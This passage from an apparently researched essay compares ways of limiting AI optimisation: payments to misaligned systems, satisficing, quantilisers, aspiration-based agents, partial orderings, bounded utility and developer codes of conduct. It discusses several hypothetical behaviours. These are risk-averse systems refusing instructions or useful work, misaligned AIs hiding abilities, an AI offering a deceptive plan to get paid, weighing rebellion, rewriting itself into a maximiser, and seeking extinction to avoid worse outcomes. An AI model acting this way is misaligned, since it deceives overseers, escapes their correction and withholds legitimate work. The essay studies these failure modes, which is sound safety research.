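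Paying a misaligned system could even get it to reveal abilities it would otherwise hide. Suppose completing a safety task would lower its chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A linear system would require almost 2% of the universe to do the task, while one with α = 0.01 would require $1.99.

Paying a system for good work is harder when nobody can tell good work from bad. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a system asked for a plan to align its more powerful successor might offer an appealing plan that gets it paid but doesn't work. Thornley proposes a base payment for any plan that looks reasonable, and a later bonus if humanity survives. The bonus gives the system an incentive to offer a plan that works, but the base payment limits how strong that incentive can be.

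| Base payment | Rebels only if chance of success exceeds | Most utility a bonus can add |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 63% | 0.37 |
| $500 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

With a base payment of $500, the system would decline to offer an honest but unwelcome plan if doing so carried even a 0.7% chance of losing that payment. Thornley therefore suggests making the base payment almost unconditional, or reducing it. For a system that is sure of its base payment, the two figures in each row add up to 1, so raising the payment makes rebellion less attractive but also leaves less room to reward good work.

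## Choosing without maximising

Even a very risk-averse system picks the option with the highest expected utility, though that option may be strange and score only slightly better than an ordinary one. Other proposals keep the utility function but change the rule for choosing.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for the way he thought people and firms often decide. They set a threshold for what is good enough, look at options as they come up, and take the first that reaches it. The good can still be open-ended, because reaching the threshold ends the search.

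People who satisfice tend to choose something ordinary because ordinary options come to mind first, but the rule doesn't require this. For example, a satisficer that values paperclips linearly and accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9 could choose a very unusual plan.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Order a box of ten, with a 95% chance that it arrives | 9.5 | 9.5 |
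| Try for 10^101 paperclips, with one chance in 10^100 | 10 | almost 0 |
| Seize the world's wire factories, with a 99.99% chance of a trillion paperclips | about a trillion | 9.999 |

All three plans pass. Capping utility at ten paperclips rules out the long shot but not the seizure. Which plan the agent adopts depends on the order in which it finds them, and a powerful search might not find the stationery shop plan first.

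Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer also has no objection to rewriting itself as a maximiser. Measured by a given utility function, a maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer in the same position, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So if some strategy would reach the satisficer's threshold, becoming a maximiser would reach it too. For an agent that can edit its own code, this may be easier than working out a complicated strategy.

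Readers objected that a satisficer already expecting 9 paperclips has no need to change. Armstrong replied that an agent content to remain as it is might never get anything done. Another reader gave an example in which the satisficer does need to change. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser. She could avoid the rewrite by choosing a strategy before the toss, but to reach her threshold she would still have to refuse the 9 and take the 10, as a maximiser would.

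"Wants" is therefore too strong in most cases, because a satisficer is indifferent between acceptable options. But if one of those options is dangerous, the satisficer may still choose it.

A threshold on the proxy also doesn't show designers where the proxy stops being useful. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a rule he calls "chill optimization", under which people let a system maximise a proxy until they notice things getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because the damage may come late or have another cause.

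### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise alternative while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her quantiliser chooses at random from the better options in a distribution of actions that its designers trust. The procedure is:

1. Start with a trusted distribution, such as the plans that competent people might make, weighted by how likely they are to make them.
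2. Rank the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. Pick one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If q is 0.01, a designer could approximate this by drawing 10,000 plans from the distribution, scoring them, and picking one at random from the best 100.

The guarantee follows from how much the procedure can raise any plan's probability. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of plan a, and h(a) the harm it would do, which is never negative. The plans that survive step 3 had a total probability of q, so step 4 multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. The others drop to zero. No plan ends up with a probability above p(a)/q, so

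expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm under the trusted distribution).

If the trusted people cause $50 of harm per task on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes at most $5,000 per task on average. If one in a million of their plans would be catastrophic, the quantiliser's risk is at most one in 10,000. The argument works for every possible h, so nobody has to know what the harm is.

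Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule gave some plan a probability above p(a)/q, the guarantee would fail whenever that plan caused all the harm. The rule must therefore keep every plan's probability at or below this limit. It achieves the highest expected utility by giving each plan the maximum probability allowed, starting with the highest-ranked plan and continuing until the probabilities add up to one.

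This limit is stricter than a penalty for drifting from a starting policy. That penalty can stay tiny even when a chatbot becomes trillions of times more likely to give a very rare answer. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make such an answer at most 100 times more likely.

Choosing q means trading off a better score against a stronger guarantee. Suppose the scores in the trusted distribution are standard normal, and its plans do an average of 0.02 units of harm that the score doesn't measure.

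| Fraction kept | Average score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20 | −16.63 |

The average score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/q. Here the top tenth gives a much better guarantee than the top thousandth.

### Where the guarantee fails

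The guarantee is useful only if disasters are rare enough under the trusted distribution. If one in 50 ordinary plans leads to disaster, then with q at 0.01 the bound on the risk is 200%, which offers no protection.

Ordinary actions might also do great harm and great good in roughly equal amounts. Suppose the hidden effects are worth +1,000 for half the trusted plans and −1,000 for the other half. The hidden effects of the plans chosen by the people the quantiliser learned from then average zero. But if the 1% of plans with the best scores all come from the harmful half, the quantiliser loses 1,000 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

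Repeated decisions cause a different problem. Suppose trusted clerks send a payment to a certain account on 1% of days, independently of what they did before. One payment is harmless, but ten in a row would empty the reserves. The clerks have one chance in 10^20 of doing this in any given ten days. If the payment scores best, a quantiliser that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.01 makes it every day and empties the reserves. Its expected harm would be at most 100 times the clerks' if the harm from each day's choice added up separately, but here the harm comes from the payments in combination. Designers could have the agent quantilise a whole ten-day plan, which keeps the risk to at most one in 10^18, but the agent could then apply its hundredfold selection only once every ten days instead of daily.

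The limit on probabilities applies to good plans too. If only one in a billion of the plans trusted scientists would propose contains a working cure, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan at most once in 10 million tries. Making success likely would require a q close to one in a billion, and the harm could then also be a billion times greater. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) concludes that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where everything important is either in the score or in what the demonstrators do. He was unsure whether any pivotal task meets these conditions.

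Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games where the score was a poor proxy for the real task. Maximisers scored highly in all three but failed at the real task. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers, trained to imitate the highest-scoring human runs, did better than the maximisers in each game.

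But quantilisers had less success against plain imitation. The version trained on the top 1% of runs was much better than the imitator at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two games. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball data included just 380 human games, so the top 1% was about four games, which may explain the poor result. The experiments support quantilising over maximising a bad proxy, but give only weak evidence that quantilising improves on copying people.

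### Aiming for a range

Quantilisers still treat a higher score as better, but the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that don't. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), an agent is given an "aspiration", a set of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more quantities. An aspiration resembles a homeostatic objective, but the agent gets no score that rises as it approaches the target.

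Suppose a system that arranges clinic visits has to make the expected number of visits exactly 100. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could bring about afterwards. If it extends opening hours, the range is 40 to 140, and 100 is 60% of the way up. It extends the hours, after which demand is equally likely to be high or low.

| Demand | Range still possible | New target, 60% of the way up |
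|---|---|---|
| High | 60 to 200 | 144 |
| Low | 20 to 80 | 56 |

The two new targets average 100, so the original aspiration still holds. The agent passes the relevant target on to its next decision and repeats the process.

Sometimes an action's range doesn't include the target. Suppose the target is 100 expected visits, but sending reminders could lead to at most 80 and opening a second clinic to at least 120. The agent can choose between them with a fair coin, then aim for 80 if it sends reminders or 120 if it opens the clinic, which averages 100. But a target at the edge of an action's range forces the agent to maximise or minimise from then on. Aiming for an interval, such as 90 to 110, leaves it more freedom.

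To handle several quantities at once, the algorithm finds reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, whose expected results surround an acceptable point. It then steers between them. The computation needed for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions. Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm fulfils any aspiration that overlaps the region between these results, and that suitable reference policies exist whenever the aspiration is achievable. They could not prove how long it takes to find these policies. In tests on small random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and they conjecture that this holds more widely.

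The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent knows exactly how the environment works, and that the agent never returns to a state it has left. Preliminary experiments suggest that an agent with a single quantity can find its reference policies by reinforcement learning. Those policies are the ones that maximise and minimise the quantity, so designers would have to compute the behaviour they are trying to avoid, even if the agent seldom follows it.

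An expected total is also a poor guide to any single outcome. A 1% chance of 10,000 visits and a 99% chance of none has an expected value of 100. Designers can add limits on the probability of particular events, for example by requiring that at least 90% of urgent patients are seen and that the chance of overspending is at most 5%. They can also have the agent favour actions that keep the total predictable, or that avoid putting the agent in a position to cause disorder in its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against optimising even these safety measures, and suggest using them to weight a random choice instead.

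In the comments on *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (revised 2024), Heitzig explains that his team's aspirations include a desired probability of success well below 100%. This addresses the problem of an agent with a capped goal seeking ever greater certainty that it has reached it. If the acceptable range is 95% to 97%, an agent that checks its work until it is 99.99% sure has missed its target.

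### Leaving some options unranked

Every rule so far needs designers to put numbers on what they care about. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective function at all. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from theorems in population ethics, including several by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a handful of plausible principles. One of them works like this:

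1. Some population A, say 1,000 people with excellent lives, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Make those 1,000 people slightly happier and add a crowd of people whose lives are just worth living. The result, B, is no worse than A.
3. If the crowd is large enough, sharing welfare equally at a level slightly above the crowd's gives a population C that is at least as good as B.
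4. Make everyone in C slightly happier, though still barely above zero, and the result, D, is better than C.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that D is better than A, but step 1 implies that A is at least as good as D.

Eckersley's solution is a partial ordering, which represents uncertainty by leaving some pairs of options unranked. He proves that at least two links in such a cycle must be unranked, for example A against D and B against C. If only A and D were unranked, the other links would still make D better than A. Another way to represent uncertainty is to give each ranking a probability, such as a 70% probability that one option is better.

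The agent then needs some way to act when it can't rank its options. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, or look for an option that is clearly better. Eckersley considers none of these ideal. Careless choices between unranked options can also leave the agent worse off than when it started. Suppose an agent prefers an 11-bed clinic to a 10-bed one but can't rank either against a school. It might swap the larger clinic for the school, and then the school for the smaller clinic. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse.

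An agent that acts only when all its candidate rankings agree would not turn the world into one good if some ranking valued a different good. But this rule does not protect a good that every ranking leaves out. Eckersley conjectures that there is a connection between uncertain objectives and avoiding severe unintended consequences.

### The price of holding back

All these agents give up some performance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilising a language model's outputs probably can't compete with training a bigger model for longer. Keeping the top 1% of outputs takes about 100 samples and provides 6.6 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 100), while 20 bits takes about a million. One reply is that quantilisers are meant to replace more dangerous systems on tasks that need little selection.

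Heitzig argues that non-maximising agents need not be weak, because maximising an imperfect proxy tends to give poor results on the real goal, as it did in the recommender example. But a company that sells advertising earns more from a recommender that maximises revenue and engagement, and its users suffer the poor results. A developer benefits from holding back only when over-optimisation harms the developer itself, so competitors may still choose to maximise. Heitzig's agenda includes designing agents that cooperate to punish optimisers. Such agents would need considerable power, which is hard to reconcile with his aim that no agent should acquire too much power.

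A non-maximising agent might also build a maximising one. Satisficing doesn't rule this out. A quantiliser rarely does it if people in the trusted distribution rarely do, but if those people routinely delegate their work to powerful optimisers, the guarantee doesn't keep it rare. An aspiration-based agent has a reason not to build a machine that maximises clinic visits, since the total would overshoot the acceptable range. It could still build one that maximises the chance of landing in that range, unless another part of the aspiration rules that out.

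Other critics say that the danger is a capable agent with the wrong goals, whether or not it maximises. In the comments on Heitzig's essay, one argues that turning 10% of the world into paperclips and filling the rest with other things we don't care about is no better than turning all of it into paperclips. Heitzig replies that people might survive the loss of 10% of the world, and that he considers non-optimisation necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also says he has not yet seen a formal argument that non-maximisers would be as likely as maximisers to seek power.

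A simple count suggests that some agents that don't maximise would still be biased towards actions that leave more outcomes open. In the earlier example, an agent can shut down or enter a room with 99 places to settle, and 100 different rewards are shuffled among these outcomes. A satisficer that picks at random from the best 50 outcomes enters the room 99% of the time, as often as a patient maximiser, because 99 of the 100 outcomes are in the room. A quantiliser whose trusted distribution gives shutdown a 50% chance is less biased. With q at 0.5, it enters the room about half the time on average, because its choice depends on what trusted people would do as well as on how many outcomes each action leaves open.

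## When more of a good really is better

Designers might one day specify exactly the right good, such as welfare or knowledge, rather than a proxy for it. Over-optimisation would then be impossible, because the system would be maximising what they wanted. But a system that maximises welfare could still gamble with everyone's future, or decide that keeping today's people alive is a poor use of resources. Whether a ceiling on utility would help depends partly on how the good's actual value grows with its amount.

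### Does value level off?

According to total utilitarianism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so two galaxies with the same total wellbeing are twice as good as one. One argument for this is that the value of saving a life here shouldn't depend on how many people are flourishing in distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, note that at large scales only linear views make each region's contribution to overall value independent of the others.

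There are also reasons to think that value levels off. If diversity matters, the millionth copy of a wonderful life adds less than the first. Linear views also imply startling trade-offs. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live free and happy lives in our solar system, with little suffering and an unspoilt Earth. Humanity could eventually reach about 10^22 stars. If value is proportional to the number of stars put to the best use, a utopia around one star achieves roughly 1/10^22 of the possible value. A gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect future and extinction otherwise would then be about 10^17 times better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

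Someone can accept that ranking without taking the gamble. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, points out that a linear view of value is compatible with a rule against such gambles. The recklessness comes from combining that view with a rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected value.

To compare views, Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of that best future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5.

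Very few futures pass this test on a linear view. A civilisation that made perfect use of the whole Milky Way would score one 20-billionth, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Even using all of them might not be enough. If the value produced per unit of resources is heavy-tailed, a few uses are far better than the rest, and a civilisation that picks a merely good one still loses most of the possible value. A future with a low score need not be bleak. A reply in the online *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observes that our own world with all its harm and pain removed might also score only a tiny fraction.

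### The cost of a small mistake

Suppose an agent controls 10^12 units of resources, each of which can support one excellent life. Its theory of welfare is nearly correct but overrates simple pleasure and underrates friendship, so the agent creates lives that are each worth a thousandth of an excellent one. In the table, the linear view adds up the value of all the lives, and the two bounded views use the saturating curve 1 − e^(−x/k), with k at 10^8 excellent lives. One subtracts bad lives from good ones before applying the curve, and the other applies the curve to good and bad lives separately and then subtracts.

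| What the agent creates | Linear | Bounded, net total | Bounded, counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lives everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lives worth a thousandth as much | 0.1% | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Excellent lives, but one in 1,000 is equally bad instead | 99.8% | 100% | 0.005% |
| Lives with no value at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mistake about friendship loses 99.9% of the possible value on the linear view but almost none on the bounded views, where quantity makes up for poor quality. A bound doesn't help if the mistake removes all the value, as it would if the agent filled space with machines that only appeared to be happy.

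The third row shows that a bounded view can also be harder to satisfy than an unbounded one. When good and bad lives count separately, a billion bad lives are enough to cancel nearly all the value of the good lives, because that value has already reached its ceiling. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version, one solar system's worth of bad among 10^22 stars is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. Using the net total avoids this but has another strange result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a larger amount of happiness, adding a single common-sense utopia turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

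Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a part that value is practically linear in it. This is true of a curve such as x/(x+k) when there are vastly more lives elsewhere than humanity could add. On the saturating curve, however, lives that exist elsewhere whatever humanity does don't affect how its options compare, so the hundred-millionth extra life is still worth much less than the first. Their conclusion that most plausible views set a narrow target therefore depends partly on which curve is plausible.

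Another of their arguments treats value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can't represent futures that are worse than nothing, which seem easy to produce. Leaving out such futures is a serious problem for anyone deciding how much risk to take.

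If value really is linear, a ceiling on utility makes an agent timid enough to give up a lot of value. An agent with the saturating curve would choose 10^9 excellent lives for certain over a 99.9% chance of 10^12.

### Karnofsky's warning

Nobody knows which view of value is right. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay that this makes maximisation perilous. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Maximising something, he argued, means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. People are confused about what the good is, can't measure it reliably and disagree about it.

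Karnofsky thought that effective altruists had mostly avoided the danger because they were moderate people who also cared about ordinary decency. He became less reassured after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's best-known donors. An artificial agent built to maximise one thing might lack this moderation.

Including the agent's uncertainty about value in what it maximises leads to moderation only if returns diminish. Suppose the agent gives each theory of value a probability and chooses the action with the highest expected value across the theories. It is 60% sure that only pleasure matters and 40% sure that only achievement does, and it treats the two theories as having equal stakes. If value is linear on both, devoting all its resources to pleasure has an expected value of 0.6, while an even split has 0.5. The agent ignores achievement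 and accepts a 40% chance of creating nothing of value. With the saturating curve and 10^12 units of resources, an even split produces almost all the possible value whichever theory is true.

The agent also needs an exchange rate between theories, because a utility function's unit is arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views, each with a probability of one-third. One is unbounded, one has only a ceiling, and one has both a ceiling and a floor. They give common-sense utopia an illustrative value of 0.0001 on the unbounded view and a value of 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future scores −10,000 on the view with only a ceiling and −1 on the others.

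Consider two plans:

- The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The bold plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

The first pair of columns below scales the three views so that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on each. The second pair instead makes the worst future equally bad on the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling, which multiplies every value on the unbounded view by 10,000.

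| View | Cautious, first scale | Bold, first scale | Cautious, second scale | Bold, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.60 | 501 | 6,000 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999 | 0.77 | −999 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 | 167 | 1,667 |

On the first scale, the bold plan is far worse than extinction. On the second, it is ten times better than the cautious plan, though the agent's beliefs haven't changed. A third method, which gives values the same spread on each view, makes the cautious plan slightly better.

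Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the first scale would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former influence over familiar choices, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures, so an agent that averages theories might still behave much like a linear one. The reply to Karnofsky is therefore incomplete. An agent can be just as wrong about the exchange rate as about the good itself, and it still can't give weight to a theory that nobody has thought of.

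### The utility monster

Suppose the agent has the right theory and makes no mistakes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A theory of maximising total utility seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick was arguing that people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even to increase total utility.

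Suppose there are 100 units of food to divide between ten people and a monster. A person who gets r units gains log(1+r) in utility, and the monster gains 2r. No person gains more than 1 from a unit, while the monster always gains 2, so total utility is highest when the monster gets everything. That total is 200, compared with about 24 if each person gets ten units.

Putting a ceiling on the total doesn't change this. The saturating curve always rises, so the division with the highest total still has the highest utility. Limiting how much each being can contribute works better. If the limit is 3, the monster reaches it after 1.5 units, and the people share the other 98.5. But this fails if there are many monsters. A thousand of them could take a tenth of a unit each and contribute 0.2 each, well below the limit. The total would still be 200, and the people would again get nothing.

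Digital minds could make this a practical problem. If a computer could support a thousand happy minds with the energy that keeps one person comfortable, a perfect maximiser of total welfare would have a reason to replace the person, even though it had misunderstood nothing. Someone who thinks this outcome is wrong must either reject total welfare as the correct measure of value or accept limits on how an agent may promote it.

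Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure how digital minds should be treated. They worry that people might own and neglect beings who matter morally, but also that digital beings with full voting rights could soon outnumber humans and control society. That would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important.

### Caution about terrible futures

Making a welfare maximiser strongly risk-averse would stop it from risking a good future for a slightly better one, but might make it dangerous in another way. Thornley and MacAskill raise this problem in their Forethought proposal for risk-averse AI. If a system cares only about human welfare, and resources convert into welfare at a constant rate, then it will be as risk-averse about welfare as it is about resources.

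The danger comes from utility having no lower bound. Suppose the system's utility is 1 − e^(−x), where extinction has x = 0, a wonderful future has x = 10 and a hellish one has x = −40. The wonderful future then has a utility of almost 1, and the hellish one about −2.4 × 10^17. If humanity's future has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being hellish and will otherwise be wonderful, its expected utility is about −235,000, so the system would prefer extinction, which has a utility of 0. If utility were linear in x, the same risk would barely lower the expected utility.

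Such a system might refuse instructions that slightly raise the risk of catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill warn that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse.

Other valuable goals have a similar problem. A system that cared only about producing AI safety research might refuse useful work that slightly raised the chance of someone destroying all such research.

Adding a floor would limit the influence of the worst futures, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful floor implausible. If the world were already close to it, making things vastly worse would hardly lower its value. An agent using the net total might then accept a gamble with equal chances of adding an arbitrarily large amount of suffering and of adding enough happiness to offset the much smaller amount of suffering that already existed.

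Thornley and MacAskill advise that any concern a risk-averse system has for welfare should at least be subject to rules, laws and people's instructions. They also doubt that companies would want a pure welfare maximiser, since it might ignore its users and work on a charitable project instead.

### What developers specify

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Thornley and MacAskill loosely characterise the aims of both documents as "constrained instruction-following", and they think their kind of risk aversion fits this better than welfare maximisation does. For a system that cares about following instructions, a catastrophe is an outcome in which it seriously disobeys, so it can usually best avoid catastrophe by obeying.

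This works if the system's goal is to follow its present instructions. If its goal were instead to minimise the total number of violations over time, it might prevent people from giving it difficult instructions, or interfere with other systems that might disobey. If its goal were to follow as many instructions as possible, obedience would become an open-ended good like any other, and the system would have a reason to generate easy requests.

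Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company describes models that are "under human control, and shaped by human direction". The code overrides the policies of the business running the model, and those policies override the user's instructions. Models must stay within their authorised scope and accept interruption, correction and shutdown. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, models may not expand their own goals and must fail a task if completing it would break a rule.

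A model that followed this code would not seize resources to promote human welfare, however much good it expected to do. When a request might enable harm, the model should weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is against what would be lost by refusing a legitimate request. But the code does not allow this weighing for its absolute prohibitions, such as those on helping to make biological weapons, or for its requirements for human control.

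The draft also rules out treating the model's own welfare as a good to promote. It rejects "the idea that models might deserve welfare", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its constitution that it is "deeply uncertain" about whether its model Claude can develop sentience or moral status. If models did have welfare and a system maximised total welfare, the models could become the utility monsters. A system that only helps people within set limits does not maximise that total, though its developers would still have to decide how to treat it.

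Microsoft hasn't settled how to define the good either. In its request for public comments, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, it asks how to be "more concrete about the meaning of 'human flourishing'". A system told to maximise flourishing would need an exact definition, while one that takes instructions can ask people what they want. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its code of conduct, and it expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.
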